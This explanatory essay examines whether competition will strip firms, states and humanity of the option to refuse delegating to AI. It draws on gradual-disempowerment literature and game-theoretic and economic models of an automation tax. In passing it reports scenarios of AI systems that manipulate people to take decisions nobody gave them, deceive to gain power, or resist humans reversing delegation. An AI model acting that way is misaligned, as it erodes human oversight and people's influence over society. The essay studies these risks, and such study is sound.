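# Competitive pressure and society's ability to refuse delegation to AI

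## What does it mean to keep control by choosing whether to use AI?

Companies, governments and individuals are handing more of their work to artificial intelligence (AI), including driving cars, trading stocks, drafting contracts and operating military drones. In each case a person or an organisation chose to use the AI. Many people find that reassuring because, if AI acts only where humans deploy it, humans can stay in control by declining to deploy it or by stopping. Critics reply that competition can take the choice away. A firm whose rivals automate may have to do the same or close, and a state whose rivals automate their armies may see no safe way to hold back. The dispute bears on the larger AI safety question of whether people could lose their influence over society through many ordinary decisions to adopt AI, without any machine seizing power.

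### The case for control through choice

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a detailed version of the reassuring view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They regard AI as a tool that people "can and should remain in control of", and they think keeping control requires neither drastic policy nor a technical breakthrough.

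Their argument depends on the difference between capability and power, the ability to modify one's environment. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely. But a capable system must acquire power before anyone loses control of it, and they think people can prevent that, largely by deciding what the system is allowed to access.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organisations are slow and reluctant to hand over consequential decisions, and that a system first has to prove itself on less critical work. They imagine a robot sent out to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they trusted it with a consequential decision. Narayanan and Kapoor also listed about 50 uses of machine prediction to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who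 is likely to reoffend. Most of these still relied on decades-old statistical techniques, and they give safety as a major reason for the lag.

They expect market forces to be the main check on companies, since poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. Self-driving cars are their main example. Waymo deployed cautiously and came out ahead. Cruise moved more aggressively, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber's self-driving unit had a notoriously lax safety culture, and Uber had to sell it. Markets do fail where customers cannot judge safety, but regulation can then make companies bear the costs of their carelessness. They think this is how earlier races to the bottom in meatpacking, mining and aviation ended.

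None of this requires a person to approve each output. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that such approval usually turns into rubber-stamping or loses out to a less safe competitor. They prefer audits, monitoring and automatic cut-outs, such as the circuit breakers introduced after the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden market fall in which automated trading probably played a part. They also concede that their analysis excludes military AI and that social media went badly, with TikTok pushing its competitors toward feeds that rely more on recommendation algorithms while regulators were slow to act.

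The view is also compatible with AI becoming much more capable. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They still hold that the speed of human and organisational change will determine how quickly AI has its effects.

The strongest version of the claim is that AI acts only where people deploy it, and that they deploy it first where mistakes do little harm, notice when the results are bad, and then withdraw it or a regulator makes them. The claim depends heavily on that last step, because some faults show up only in use. The health-records company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped physicians with false alarms. A hospital that discovered this could switch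 the tool off, provided its doctors could still spot sepsis without it.

### Delegation and the option to refuse

From here on, delegation means handing a task or decision to an AI system so that no person does or decides it case by case. Advice falls outside this definition. *Choose Your Agent* (2026), a study of negotiation among several parties, separates AI advisers and coaches from AI delegates, and the user cedes the decision only to a delegate. The line between advice and delegation is blurry in practice. A loan officer who signs off four hundred machine recommendations a day without reading them has delegated the decision, even if making it is formally her job.

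Some writers treat delegation itself as close to a loss of control. The essay *Keep The Future Human* says meaningful human control requires that people not delegate key decisions to AI. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, lists such delegation under "loss of human agency and autonomy". Defenders of control through choice would object that this conflates delegation with losing control, since someone who hands over a task and can take it back tomorrow has given up very little. They care about the option to refuse, meaning the ability to decline delegation, or withdraw it later, without intolerable consequences.

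The last clause of that definition is the most important, as an everyday case shows. Many legal systems let people argue their own case in court. Few people facing a serious lawsuit regard this as much of a choice, because without a lawyer they would probably lose the case, and perhaps their house. Appearing alone is a formal option, meaning that no rule forbids it, but an option is effective only if a person can also take it without ruin. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how AI could erode human influence step by step, uses the need for lawyers as its model of a service with no viable opt-out. It suggests that people may one day need AI in the same way to take part in important areas of culture.

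What counts as ruin depends on who is refusing. A wealthy litigant, for example, can lose a suit and carry on. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) makes a similar point about AI that steers major, irrevocable life choices. It argues that people may seem to have a meaningful choice while their capacity to make it weakens, and that disadvantaged people are least able to withstand the harm when the AI misdirects them. The option to refuse is therefore more effective for some people than for others, and many members of a society can have almost no effective option even if the average is high.

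### Who holds the option

The claim that people can always say no to AI does not specify which people. The option to refuse can belong to a single person, a firm, a profession, a state or, in principle, humanity as a whole, and one of these can gain or lose it without the others doing so.

Suppose a translator would rather work without machine translation, but her competitors use it and halve their prices. No law obliges her to follow, but her clients leave, and she loses her effective option to refuse. Her profession might still have one. If translators could agree that certified documents need a human translator, and could enforce that rule, none of them would lose clients to a colleague who works faster. The state could impose the same rule by statute. This is collective refusal, which binds rivals together through law, contract, treaty or custom. Its appeal is that it removes the penalty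 for refusing first.

Refusing to use AI also has drawbacks. Kapoor and colleagues count bans on AI-enabled legal advice and resistance to self-driving cars as obstacles to progress. When a profession refuses AI on everyone's behalf, clients who wanted the cheap AI service can no longer get it.

A government can also lose the choice of whether to use AI while its citizens still have that choice in their private lives. They may be free to write their own letters and drive their own cars even though their government believes it cannot defend the country without AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect states to face this kind of pressure, because a country that relied on humans for its defence might fall behind one that gave more power to AI.

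Humanity is the most unusual holder on the list because no institution decides on its behalf. It can refuse only if enough states act together or if refusal spreads by custom. Someone who says "we can switch it off" may mean that a user can close an app or that great powers can agree on a treaty, and showing that the first is easy does little to show that the second is.

### Three ways to lose it

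People lose the option to refuse AI when refusing becomes too costly, when they no longer have the skill to do without it, or when nobody offers a human alternative. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority*, a 2024 wiki page by Katja Grace and others, suggests that human control of a car may soon become disadvantageous and rare. If that happens, insurers might charge human drivers so much that only the rich could afford to drive. Someone who could pay might not have driven for fifteen years and be unsafe on the road. Even a rich, practised driver might find that no manufacturer sells a car with a steering wheel.

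Competitive pressure is the loss of customers, income, security or position that those who refuse to delegate to AI suffer when their rivals delegate. Adoption is forced when this pressure is so strong that an adopter would lose its business or position by refusing. The adopter may dislike the technology and may even think it makes the whole industry worse off.

People can lose skills by delegating to AI even when they face no competitive pressure. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) distinguishes rational delegation from what it calls preference inversion. A rational delegator uses AI because it does the job better, and either keeps the ability to do the job unaided or knows accurately what she has given up. Preference inversion requires all three of these conditions: the person prefers to keep delegating, can no longer do the task unaided to the required standard,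 and discounts or denies the loss.

A person who knows exactly which skill she has given up is rational by this definition, but she has still lost the option to refuse, because she can no longer do the task herself. Her awareness may lead her to want the skill again and relearn it, whereas a population that does not notice the loss may, as the paper warns, feel no desire to reclaim anything.

Deskilling, the loss of skill in a person or of skilled work in an occupation, can begin before a machine takes over. Kulveit and colleagues describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms and individuals who expect AI to take over a task stop paying to train people for it, so the expectation helps create dependence on AI.

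A customer may have the money and skill to deal with a human clerk but find that her bank has closed its counters. Her willingness to refuse AI hardly matters then, because the bank and the other customers who stopped coming have already made the choice.

These routes reinforce one another. When doing work without AI is expensive, people delegate it, their unused skills fade, and providers of the human version lose their customers and close. This ends in lock-in, where leaving a technology costs more than staying with it, even if another path would have been better. The route a holder took there matters because a subsidy or a ban on the machine can cancel a price disadvantage fairly quickly, but neither can produce experienced surgeons or translators within a year.

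### What disempowerment means

Losing the option to refuse a technology is different from losing power over one's life or society. Disempowerment means that people lose the ability to command resources or influence what happens to their society. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes three forms of it. He is mainly concerned with AI systems that seize power, but he identifies the spread of AI into ever more contexts as a separate route to disempowerment, because it might make the world too complex for humans to understand and meaningfully shape. His three categories also fit this second route.

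He starts from two notions of power. Power-over is the ability to get others to do what they otherwise would not, and power-to is the capacity to take a broad range of actions. Being under someone else's power need not disempower you. A good basketball coach, for example, decides how the team trains, but does so with the players' consent and for their benefit. *Domination* is illegitimate power-over. *Incapacitation* is the loss of power-to, especially the capacity to build a flourishing life, with food, shelter, social ties and some meaning. *Disenfranchisement* is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

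When one party gains power-over, another becomes subject to it, but a party can gain power-to without anyone else losing any. In Bales's example, a researcher cures cancer and grows rich, and the patients can also do more than before. A rise in what AI systems can do therefore does not by itself show that people can do less. Anyone who argues that AI disempowers people has to explain how that loss comes about.

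Kulveit and colleagues also distinguish two degrees of disempowerment, relative and absolute. In relative disempowerment, people stay prosperous while their share of influence shrinks. Labour's share of national income might fall toward zero while people live well on investments or government payments. Elections might continue while politicians turn to AI systems for advice on which laws to pass and how to write them. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy, for instance because AI systems outbid them for land and energy, or they lose basic freedoms to a state that no longer needs their labour, taxes or military service. Relative disempowerment looks much like Bales's disenfranchisement. Absolute disempowerment adds incapacitation and often domination.

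How long a loss of control lasts also matters. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI chatbots, examines "situational" disempowerment in individual users and distinguishes it from the more permanent and structural kind. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reserves the term "permanent disempowerment" for cases in which people have lost their influence and can never realistically regain it. Dependence or temporary delegation does not qualify. By that standard, the ability to withdraw AI is valuable mainly as a way to regain lost influence.

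### The opposing argument

The case against control through choice, which gradual-disempowerment writers have pressed hardest, comes down to five premises.

1. **Delegating gives an advantage.** Those who hand a task to AI get it done more cheaply, faster or better than those who keep people on it.
2. **Competition punishes those who refuse.** Rivals turn that advantage into customers, income, security or position, until holding out means ruin.
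3. **Reliance erodes the capacity to go back.** Skills, training and human services wither while the machine does the work, so withdrawal becomes harder the longer it waits.
4. **Collective refusal fails.** Rivals who would all prefer restraint cannot agree on it, or cannot enforce what they agree.
5. **Without the option to refuse, people lose influence over outcomes.** Those who can no longer decline or withdraw AI also lose their say over what it does to their lives and their society.

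If delegating to AI brings an advantage and refusing is punished, a single firm or state has no effective option to refuse. A society that could bind all the competitors at once could still refuse, so the argument also needs the premise that collective refusal fails. Once the skills needed to work without AI have eroded, society can't reverse the delegation even where competition has eased or a law has passed. Each of these premises can hold in one trade and fail in another.

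AI Impacts describes a similar argument in which AI systems become much better than humans at making decisions, so people hand most decisions to them, and the systems can also use manipulation to take decisions nobody gave them. The five premises above don't depend on manipulation, but the final step is the same: people who cede decisions lose influence. The main objection to this step, given on the same page, is that people already own software far superior to themselves at many tasks, and owning it does not generally seem to have disempowered them.

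## Who argues that competition will take the choice away, and how?

The worry that people could lose the choice of whether to rely on machines is older than computers. At first, the worry was mainly that people would come to need machines too much to give them up. Competition between firms and between states became central later, when AI researchers took up the argument. Kulveit and colleagues combined the two ideas in *Gradual Disempowerment*, the fullest version of the case.

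### Dependence on machines

In 1863, the English writer Samuel Butler argued in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a half-joking letter to a New Zealand newspaper, that machines were developing far faster than animals and would one day rule over people. He urged his readers to destroy every machine immediately. Any objection that this was impossible, he wrote, would prove that "the mischief is already done". His test of servitude was whether people could still get rid of the machines, which is close to asking whether they have an effective option to refuse.

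Samuel Butler explained why people might not refuse machines in *The Machines*, a chapter of his novel *Erewhon* (1872). An Erewhonian writer warns that steam power has allowed the population to grow, so that suddenly withdrawing it would be like doubling the number of people without adding any food. He sees the danger in the many people who seem ready to accept rule by machines, reasoning that the change will be gradual and that most people will accept any arrangement that gives them better food and clothing at a lower price. He rejects this reasoning and wants the country to destroy every mechanical improvement of the last three hundred years. An earlier chapter adds that anyone who neglects to improve his machines falls behind in competition. But the treatise persuades the Erewhonians to refuse, and they destroy machinery throughout the country. The one serious reply in the novel is that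 a machine is only an extra limb, an early form of the view that AI is a tool.

*Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), a *Wired* article by a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, brought the argument to a wide audience. It quoted a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people and wounded many others. Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane but saw some merit in the reasoning of this passage. Kaczynski supposes that machines come to do everything better than people. People let the machines make more and more decisions because the results are better, until the decisions needed to run society are too complex for any human to make. Turning the machines off would then "amount to suicide".

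The drift described in that passage could happen without competition, even under a single world government. Kaczynski also considers the case where people keep control, and expects that a tiny elite would hold it and no longer need anyone else's work. Joy's article takes its argument about competition from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected robotic industries to bid up the price of matter, energy and space until people could not afford to live. Moravec thought governments could delay this, perhaps for a long time, by using taxes to support people from the robots' output.

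### Competition between firms and states

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, in *What failure looks like* (2019), explained how machines could outperform people and still steer society badly. Trial and error works much better on goals that are easy to measure over short periods, such as reducing reported crimes, than on goals such as actually preventing crime. Christiano expected machine learning to widen this gap, so that easily measured goals would gradually replace human intentions in determining society's direction. People would grow richer for a while, and informed observers would disagree about whether anything was wrong. Some states might slow down, but he expected them to "rapidly fall behind economically and militarily", a claim he did not defend further.

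In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, Christiano later gave another reason why people might be unable to go back. He imagined people delegating their work to 100 billion AI workers. AIs would then be doing almost everything in the world, and they would not want people to reverse the change. Butler's and Kaczynski's arguments do not depend on the machines resisting, since people would be stuck even if the machines were passive.

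Andrew Critch's post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) focuses on competition itself, describing processes that tend toward the same result whoever carries out each step. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up, and it hardly matters who walks in front. In his AI example, a "production web", companies adopt software that manages their staff, those that hold back fall behind, and the most automated firms begin to trade mainly with one another. By the time people see that these firms no longer serve them, they depend on the firms for basic needs and nobody can shut the firms down.

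Critch retells the story with software replacing engineers before managers, and again with banks and regulators that try to keep up. In the last version, countries with strict rules loosen them or lose significance. Every version ends the same way, but this is weak evidence that the outcome is robust, since Critch wrote them all. His restaurant example also offers some hope. It can be easier to persuade the whole group to go elsewhere than to persuade one member to leave it, so collective refusal might work even when refusing alone would not. He therefore recommends reducing competitive pressure, and he cites policy research on industries where competition raised standards.

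In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety describes competitive pressure as evolution. He argues that natural selection acts on any systems that compete and vary, including AI systems. He expects competition among companies and militaries to favour AI agents that automate human roles, deceive others and gain power. He says these agents need no selfish motive. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, counts an AI as selfish if it helps people build AI that is more intelligent but harder to interpret, because that reduces human control.

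Much depends on what the selection rewards. Butler thought that machines had evolved through their usefulness to people, as animals and plants evolve through natural selection. If buyers can recognise safe AI and are free to choose it, selection could produce obedient machines, much as breeding produced obedient dogs. Hendrycks's conclusion is more plausible where rivalry forces buyers to choose whichever AI helps them win, even if they would prefer a safer one.

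### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues begin by asking why economies and governments serve people. People steer them deliberately by voting, striking, boycotting companies and choosing what to buy. But institutions also depend on people's work, and Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may do more to keep them serving people. It is hard to notice because nobody has seen a society without it.

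Firms cater to consumers because consumers have money, and most consumers have money because they can do useful work. Labour has received about 60 percent of US national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of it. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government that depends on its citizens' output has a reason to educate them, and one that depends on human police, troops or guards, as even a dictator does, has to consider that they may refuse an order. Culture depends on people too, since an ideology that destroys its followers usually dies out.

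Earlier machines left most of this dependence in place because they took over narrow tasks. A calculator does the arithmetic, but someone still has to know what to calculate and what the answer means. AI could take over that part too. If it did nearly all the work, wages would largely disappear and firms would have less reason to make what people want. Strikes would put little pressure on employers, who could carry on without the strikers. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would lose little revenue by ignoring its voters.

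Their best historical comparison is with rentier states, which live mainly on oil revenue or other income that does not come from taxing their citizens. Such governments can buy the loyalty of elites and the army, and they tend to be less responsive to the public. This supports the claim that a government's dependence on its people matters. Oil states need their people less than other states do, but they still need human officials and police, and no country has yet had a government that hardly needs its people at all. People can also have influence when their labour isn't needed, as pensioners do in many democracies.

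### Four incentives to adopt

Kulveit and colleagues give four reasons why firms would nevertheless replace people, the first of which is competitive pressure. They expect AI to make better and faster decisions about investment, supply chains and the use of resources. A firm that insisted on having people check those decisions could then fall behind rivals using the same AI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the opposite, because they think poorly controlled AI makes too many costly errors. Who is right depends on whether human checking prevents more loss than it causes through delay, and the answer probably differs between a hospital and an advertising agency.

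AI is also easier to scale than human expertise, because a firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power and run it day and night, while each new specialist takes years to train. Investors therefore have a reason to prefer firms built around AI, and a firm that relies on people could lose access to capital before it loses any customers.

The third incentive comes from gaps in the law. Employers of human workers must observe minimum wages and safety standards, make social security contributions and handle income tax. AI labour faced few comparable rules or costs when Kulveit and colleagues wrote in January 2025. This makes AI look cheaper than it would under equal treatment. A government could narrow the gap, and one of their proposals is to tax revenue from AI and use some of the money to subsidise human participation in key sectors.

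The fourth incentive is anticipatory disinvestment, which can start before the AI works well. For example, if medical students avoid radiology because they expect machines to take it over, hospitals will run short of radiologists and buy the machines, perhaps sooner than they otherwise would have. The shortage will remain even if the students' forecast turns out to be wrong.

Only competitive pressure, and perhaps the loss of investors, forces adoption in the strict sense. Cheap AI labour and a shortage of trained people can lead even a monopoly to automate. Pressure and other motives also mix outside the economy. People may turn to AI companions because these offer more patience and affection than other people do, and once much of social life passes through AI, those who avoid AI miss out on it. Governments fear falling behind other states, but they also want faster administration and officials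 who do not take bribes or build up power of their own. Even a ruler with no foreign rivals could find an obedient AI bureaucracy attractive.

### How the pressures reinforce one another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between the economy, culture and the state can work against people just as well as it can protect them. Voters could demand regulation if companies replaced their workers, and the public could turn against a government that stopped listening. But the tobacco industry spent decades using its money to shape both government policy and public attitudes. Companies that profit from AI could do the same, and each success would give them more money for the next attempt.

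Using one system to repair another can also move the problem into the system doing the repair. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the state supports everyone from taxes on AI companies. People can still buy what they need, but they now depend on the state for their income and have less influence over it because it no longer depends on them for revenue. Similarly, a government that protects citizens from manipulative AI content needs power over what they see and hear, and it could misuse that power.

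The more profit a legal limit on AI forbids, the more a company gains by getting round it. And if only some countries adopt such limits, the most powerful economies may end up being the ones whose people have the least influence, a fear that resembles the political scientist Allan Dafoe's theory of how competition constrains states. Kulveit and colleagues therefore regard limits on AI mostly as stopgaps. They think people can still intervene, but that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process. One of their suggestions involves more delegation, to AI delegates that represent people's interests and can keep up with the competition.

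The paper does not estimate how likely any of this is. It calls the risk substantial and supports that claim with mechanisms and analogies. Its chart of wages that rise and then collapse as AI takes over the last tasks comes from a simplified model of one possible future. The 50 percent figure in the paper is Critch's 2024 estimate of the chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI in a way that leads to human extinction. Even if the paper's mechanisms are real, their effects could be small, and they would matter much less if refusing AI cost most firms only a few percent of their income.

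### The shorter argument in *Superintelligence Strategy*

Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt (the former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (the founder of Scale AI) make the argument much more briefly in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a work on national security that devotes less than a page to the "erosion of control". They say that competitors will outpace anyone who refuses to let AI guide decisions. Once AI sets the speed of business, firms need more AI to keep up, and they move from letting it write emails to letting it run departments and supply chains. Eventually, in their account, society can no more switch off AI than the power grid, and people have lost the skills to take over. Armies face the same pressure, because a force without AI would be outmatched.

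Hendrycks and colleagues explain how people lose control of the machinery but say little about why it would then stop serving them, the question that takes up most of Kulveit and colleagues' paper. They are more definite about why a moratorium on AI development would fail. They argue that militaries want exactly the capabilities it would forbid, and that without verification each side would suspect the other of working in secret. They propose that states deter one another's most dangerous AI projects by threatening sabotage. Such threats are meant to restrain rivals' bids for dominance and would not stop a bank from replacing its loan officers. For ordinary economic and military uses, they advise states to adopt AI and stay competitive, which means going along with the pressure they warn about.

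### Which premises the writers defend

The table shows how each of these texts treats the five premises of the case against control through choice. "Argued" means the writer gives a reason for the premise, and "assumed" means the writer relies on it without giving one.

| Writer | Delegating gives an advantage | Competition punishes refusal | Reliance erodes the way back | Collective refusal fails | People lose influence |
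|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butler | assumed | assumed | argued | denied in the novel | argued |
| Kaczynski, quoted by Joy | assumed | absent | argued | absent | argued |
| Christiano | argued | assumed | argued | assumed | argued |
| Critch | assumed | argued | argued | left open | argued |
| Hendrycks (2023) | assumed | argued | assumed | left open | argued |
| Kulveit and colleagues | argued | argued | argued | argued | argued |
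| Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) | assumed | argued | argued | argued for a halt in development | assumed |

Most of the writers assume that delegating to AI brings an advantage. This is reasonable in scenarios where machines are far better than people, but it doesn't show whether a particular hospital or bank would gain by delegating today.

The whole case depends on the claim that collective refusal would fail, but this claim gets the least support. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons why companies and countries would be tempted to break a shared limit on AI, but temptation alone does not show that they would succeed. People are also tempted to evade taxes, and most governments still manage to collect them.

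## How can competition make refusal too costly when everyone would prefer to refuse?

Firms can be tempted to break a limit on AI that they all want. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, explains precisely how this happens. It also distinguishes similar-looking cases in which a believable promise between rivals would be enough to maintain the limit.

### Two firms and one decision

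Suppose two firms sell the same service, and each must decide whether to delegate its decisions to AI or keep people in charge of them. The profits below are invented for illustration.

| | Firm B refuses | Firm B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A refuses** | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 4, B earns 14 |
| **Firm A delegates** | A earns 14, B earns 4 | A earns 8, B earns 8 |

Firm A's manager doesn't need to know what B will do, because delegating is better by 4 either way. It brings her 14 instead of 10 if B refuses, and 8 instead of 4 if B delegates. B's manager faces the same payoffs, so both firms delegate and end up with 8 each, when they could have had 10 each by refusing. This can happen without either manager making a mistake, and even if both dislike AI. Economists call this kind of game a prisoner's dilemma.

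Suppose the two managers promise each other that they will refuse, and A's manager is certain that B's manager will keep the promise. She then expects a profit of 10 if she keeps her own promise and 14 if she breaks it. She no longer fears being left with 4, but she can still earn more by delegating.

The game changes if a firm that delegates alone earns 9 instead of 14, perhaps because the AI makes expensive mistakes or some customers leave, and the other payoffs stay the same. A firm then earns more by refusing if its rival refuses (10 rather than 9), but still earns more by delegating if its rival delegates (8 rather than 4). This is an assurance game, in which a firm has reason to delegate only if it fears that the other firm will.

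If A's manager thinks B will refuse with probability p, she expects to earn 4 + 6p by refusing and 8 + p by delegating, so refusing is better only if p is above 80 percent. A public pledge or a visible investment in training new staff might give each firm that much confidence in the other. Nobody has to enforce a pledge, because a firm that expects its rival to keep the pledge would earn less by breaking it.

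The same calculation for the prisoner's dilemma gives 4 + 6p for refusing and 8 + 6p for delegating, so delegating is better however confident a manager is that the rival will refuse. The firms need something that changes the payoffs, such as a fine of 5 on any firm that delegates. Delegating would then bring 9 if the rival refuses and 3 if it delegates, while refusing would bring 10 and 4. Both managers have good reason to support such a fine, which neither would have to pay if it worked.

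Firms also face the same rivals year after year, which gives them a reason for restraint that is missing from a single round. As the information scientist Angjelin Hila (2026) recounts in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments of repeated prisoner's dilemmas favoured tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move, over constant defection. Suppose each firm in the example would respond to a single breach by delegating permanently. A firm that breaks the agreement then gains 4 once and loses 2 in every later year. That is worth doing only if it values next year's profit at less than two thirds of this year's, and few healthy firms are that impatient. So two firms could plausibly deter each other from delegating, provided that each would notice a breach quickly and that the head start gave no lasting lead. With two hundred firms, it is much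 harder to identify and punish whoever broke the agreement.

Much of the disagreement over competitive pressure is about which of these games firms are playing. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that poorly controlled AI is bad business, which in effect means that a firm that delegates carelessly earns less than 10. *Gradual Disempowerment* implies that such a firm earns 14, or soon will.

### How long can a refuser last?

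The payoffs in the table stay fixed, whereas AI tends to get cheaper and better. A simple condition captures what this does to a firm that holds out. A refuser lasts as long as

rival's cost advantage ≤ refuser's profit margin + premium for human work

with all three measured as percentages of the price before anyone delegated. The reasoning is that a rival whose costs fall by some amount can cut its price by the same amount. The refuser can follow the price down until its own margin is gone. If customers will pay somewhat more for work done by people, it can stay that much above the rival's price.

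Suppose a firm has a profit margin of 8 percent and its customers will pay 5 percent extra for human work. It can withstand a rival's cost advantage of up to 13 percent. The rival's AI gives it an advantage of 3 percent at first, which grows by 4 percentage points a year. The firm's profit is 10 percent of the old price at the start, 6 percent after one year and 2 percent after two. Halfway through the third year the rival's advantage passes 13 percent, and from then on the firm loses money on every sale, even if it is just as committed to human work as it was at the start.

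The speed of improvement matters more here than the starting point. If the advantage grew by 1 point a year, the same firm would last ten years. If it levelled off at 12 percent, the firm could continue indefinitely with a small profit.

The condition assumes that the rival passes its whole saving on to customers. If it passed on only half, the refuser would last longer, into the sixth year, though by then the rival would have built up a lot of money to spend on advertising or on buying the refuser. The condition also assumes that owners wait for profits to reach zero, which they rarely do. If they insisted on a profit of at least 5 percent, refusal would fail sooner, in the second year.

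### The layoff trap

In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) derive payoffs like those assumed so far from the fact that workers are also customers. A firm that replaces its staff with AI keeps all the money it saves on wages, but most of the spending that its laid-off workers cut would have gone to other firms. The loss to those other firms is an externality, a cost or benefit of one actor's choice that falls on others and that the actor does not take into account.

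The two-firm table fits this story exactly. Suppose each firm starts with a profit of 10, and automating saves a firm 10 but destroys 12 of customer spending that the two firms would have shared equally. A firm that automates alone gains 10 and loses 6, so its profit rises to 14. Its rival loses the other 6 and falls to 4. If both automate, each saves 10, loses 12 and ends up with 8.

The full model, as set out in March 2026, has N identical firms in one industry, all of which can see exactly what automation will do to demand. Each firm chooses what share of its tasks to automate. A worker costs w per task and AI costs c, so automating a task saves s = w − c. Some tasks are harder to hand over than others, and a number k measures how quickly the difficulty rises as a firm automates more. Workers spend a share λ of their income on the industry's products, and in the basic version owners spend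 none of theirs on them. A displaced worker recovers a share η of the lost wage through a new job or through benefits. Each automated task therefore removes this much from the industry's sales:

ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

A firm that looks after its own profit automates the share

(s − ℓ/N) / k

of its tasks, while the share that would give all the firms together the highest profit is

(s − ℓ) / k

as long as both results lie between 0 and 1. The formulas differ only in how much of the lost demand they count. The single firm counts the part that it bears itself, ℓ/N. The gap between the two rates is ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k. Since the rivals' choices do not appear in the firm's formula, its best rate is the same whatever they do, which is why foresight does not help.

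In one of the parameter settings that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas use for their charts, there are seven firms, AI costs 30 percent of the wage, workers spend half their income in the industry, and displaced workers recover 30 percent of their lost pay. With w and k both set to 1, s is 0.70 and ℓ is 0.35. Each firm then automates 65 percent of its tasks, though the firms would jointly do best at 35 percent. The profit formula implies that automating 65 percent raises each firm's profit by about 1.6 percent of its original wage bill, compared with about 6.1 percent if all seven stopped at 35 percent.

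More competition widens the gap because each firm bears a smaller part of the damage. A monopolist bears all of it, so it has no gap. No firm automates when the number of firms, N, is at most ℓ/s.

In this example the owners would prefer less automation, but they would still want some. Having none is best for them only when ℓ is larger than s, meaning that each automated task reduces sales by more than it saves in wages. As AI gets cheaper, s approaches the full wage, which ℓ can never exceed, so owners would all prefer no AI mainly when it is only moderately cheaper than people. Anyone who also cares about workers' income would want less automation than the owners do, and would want none if they gave that income enough weight.

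#### The automation tax

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose a tax on each automated task equal to the harm it does to other firms:

τ = ℓ(1 − 1/N)

In the seven-firm example, this charge comes to 0.30, or 30 percent of the wage. Each firm then finds it most profitable to automate 35 percent of its tasks, the rate that is best for all of them. Economists call such a charge a Pigouvian tax. If the government returns the revenue to the firms in equal shares, they earn what they would have earned by cooperating. It could instead spend the money on better retraining, which would raise η and reduce the lost demand, and therefore the tax.

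Some better-known remedies do not change a firm's incentive to automate. A universal basic income adds the same amount to the industry's sales however much a firm automates. A tax on profits takes the same percentage at every level of automation, so the most profitable level does not change. Giving workers a share of profits does narrow the gap, since some of the saved wages return as spending, but a firm would not choose this because rivals would receive most of that spending.

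The firms could also try to agree among themselves to limit automation. Under the formulas, even a partial agreement could work fairly well. If six of the seven firms acted as one, they would automate 40 percent of their tasks, close to the ideal 35 percent. But the agreement would be hard to enforce. A firm can't easily see how much work its rivals have automated, and because automation is expensive to undo, punishing a firm that cheats does not restore what was lost. A tax authority could monitor automation more easily because it can demand payroll and purchasing records.

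If AI produces more than the worker it replaces, firms also automate to take customers from each other, so the tax rate has to be higher than the formula gives. If only one country introduced the tax, its automated work might move abroad.

#### How strong is the effect?

In March, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas wrote that wage adjustments, new competitors and the other policies could not eliminate the excess, and that only an automation tax could. In the August abstract, which Ganz (2026) quotes in *Marx, Keynes, and A.I.*, they dropped the word "only" but still held that the other remedies could not eliminate the excess.

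However, their own formulas allow an exception. If retraining restored displaced workers' full income, ℓ would be zero and the gap would close without any tax.

Ganz reads the paper as putting Marx's idea of coercive competition into the language of conventional economics. On this reading, competition forces each firm to do what keeps it in business, and together the firms undermine the conditions they all need. This captures the logic, but the size of the effect depends on how much spending actually disappears, and there are good reasons to doubt that the loss is always large.

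One objection is that when supply rises, prices drop and people buy more. The blog post *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* raises it against a popular account in which AI layoffs spiral without a natural brake. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model already includes falling prices, which are how firms lose revenue in it. But in the basic version, the industry produces as much as before and people pay less for it. The objection therefore weakens the claim that everybody ends up poorer more than it weakens the claim that firms automate beyond the point that is good for their profits.

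Tadepalli (2026), in *There's no such thing as pro-worker AI*, points out that automation can also create work, because when it makes a product cheaper, people may buy so much more that producing it takes more workers than before. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's analysis, if displaced workers move into better-paid jobs, η is above 1, the externality benefits rivals, and competing firms automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think this is unlikely in most economies, because workers displaced in the past had large and lasting earnings losses.

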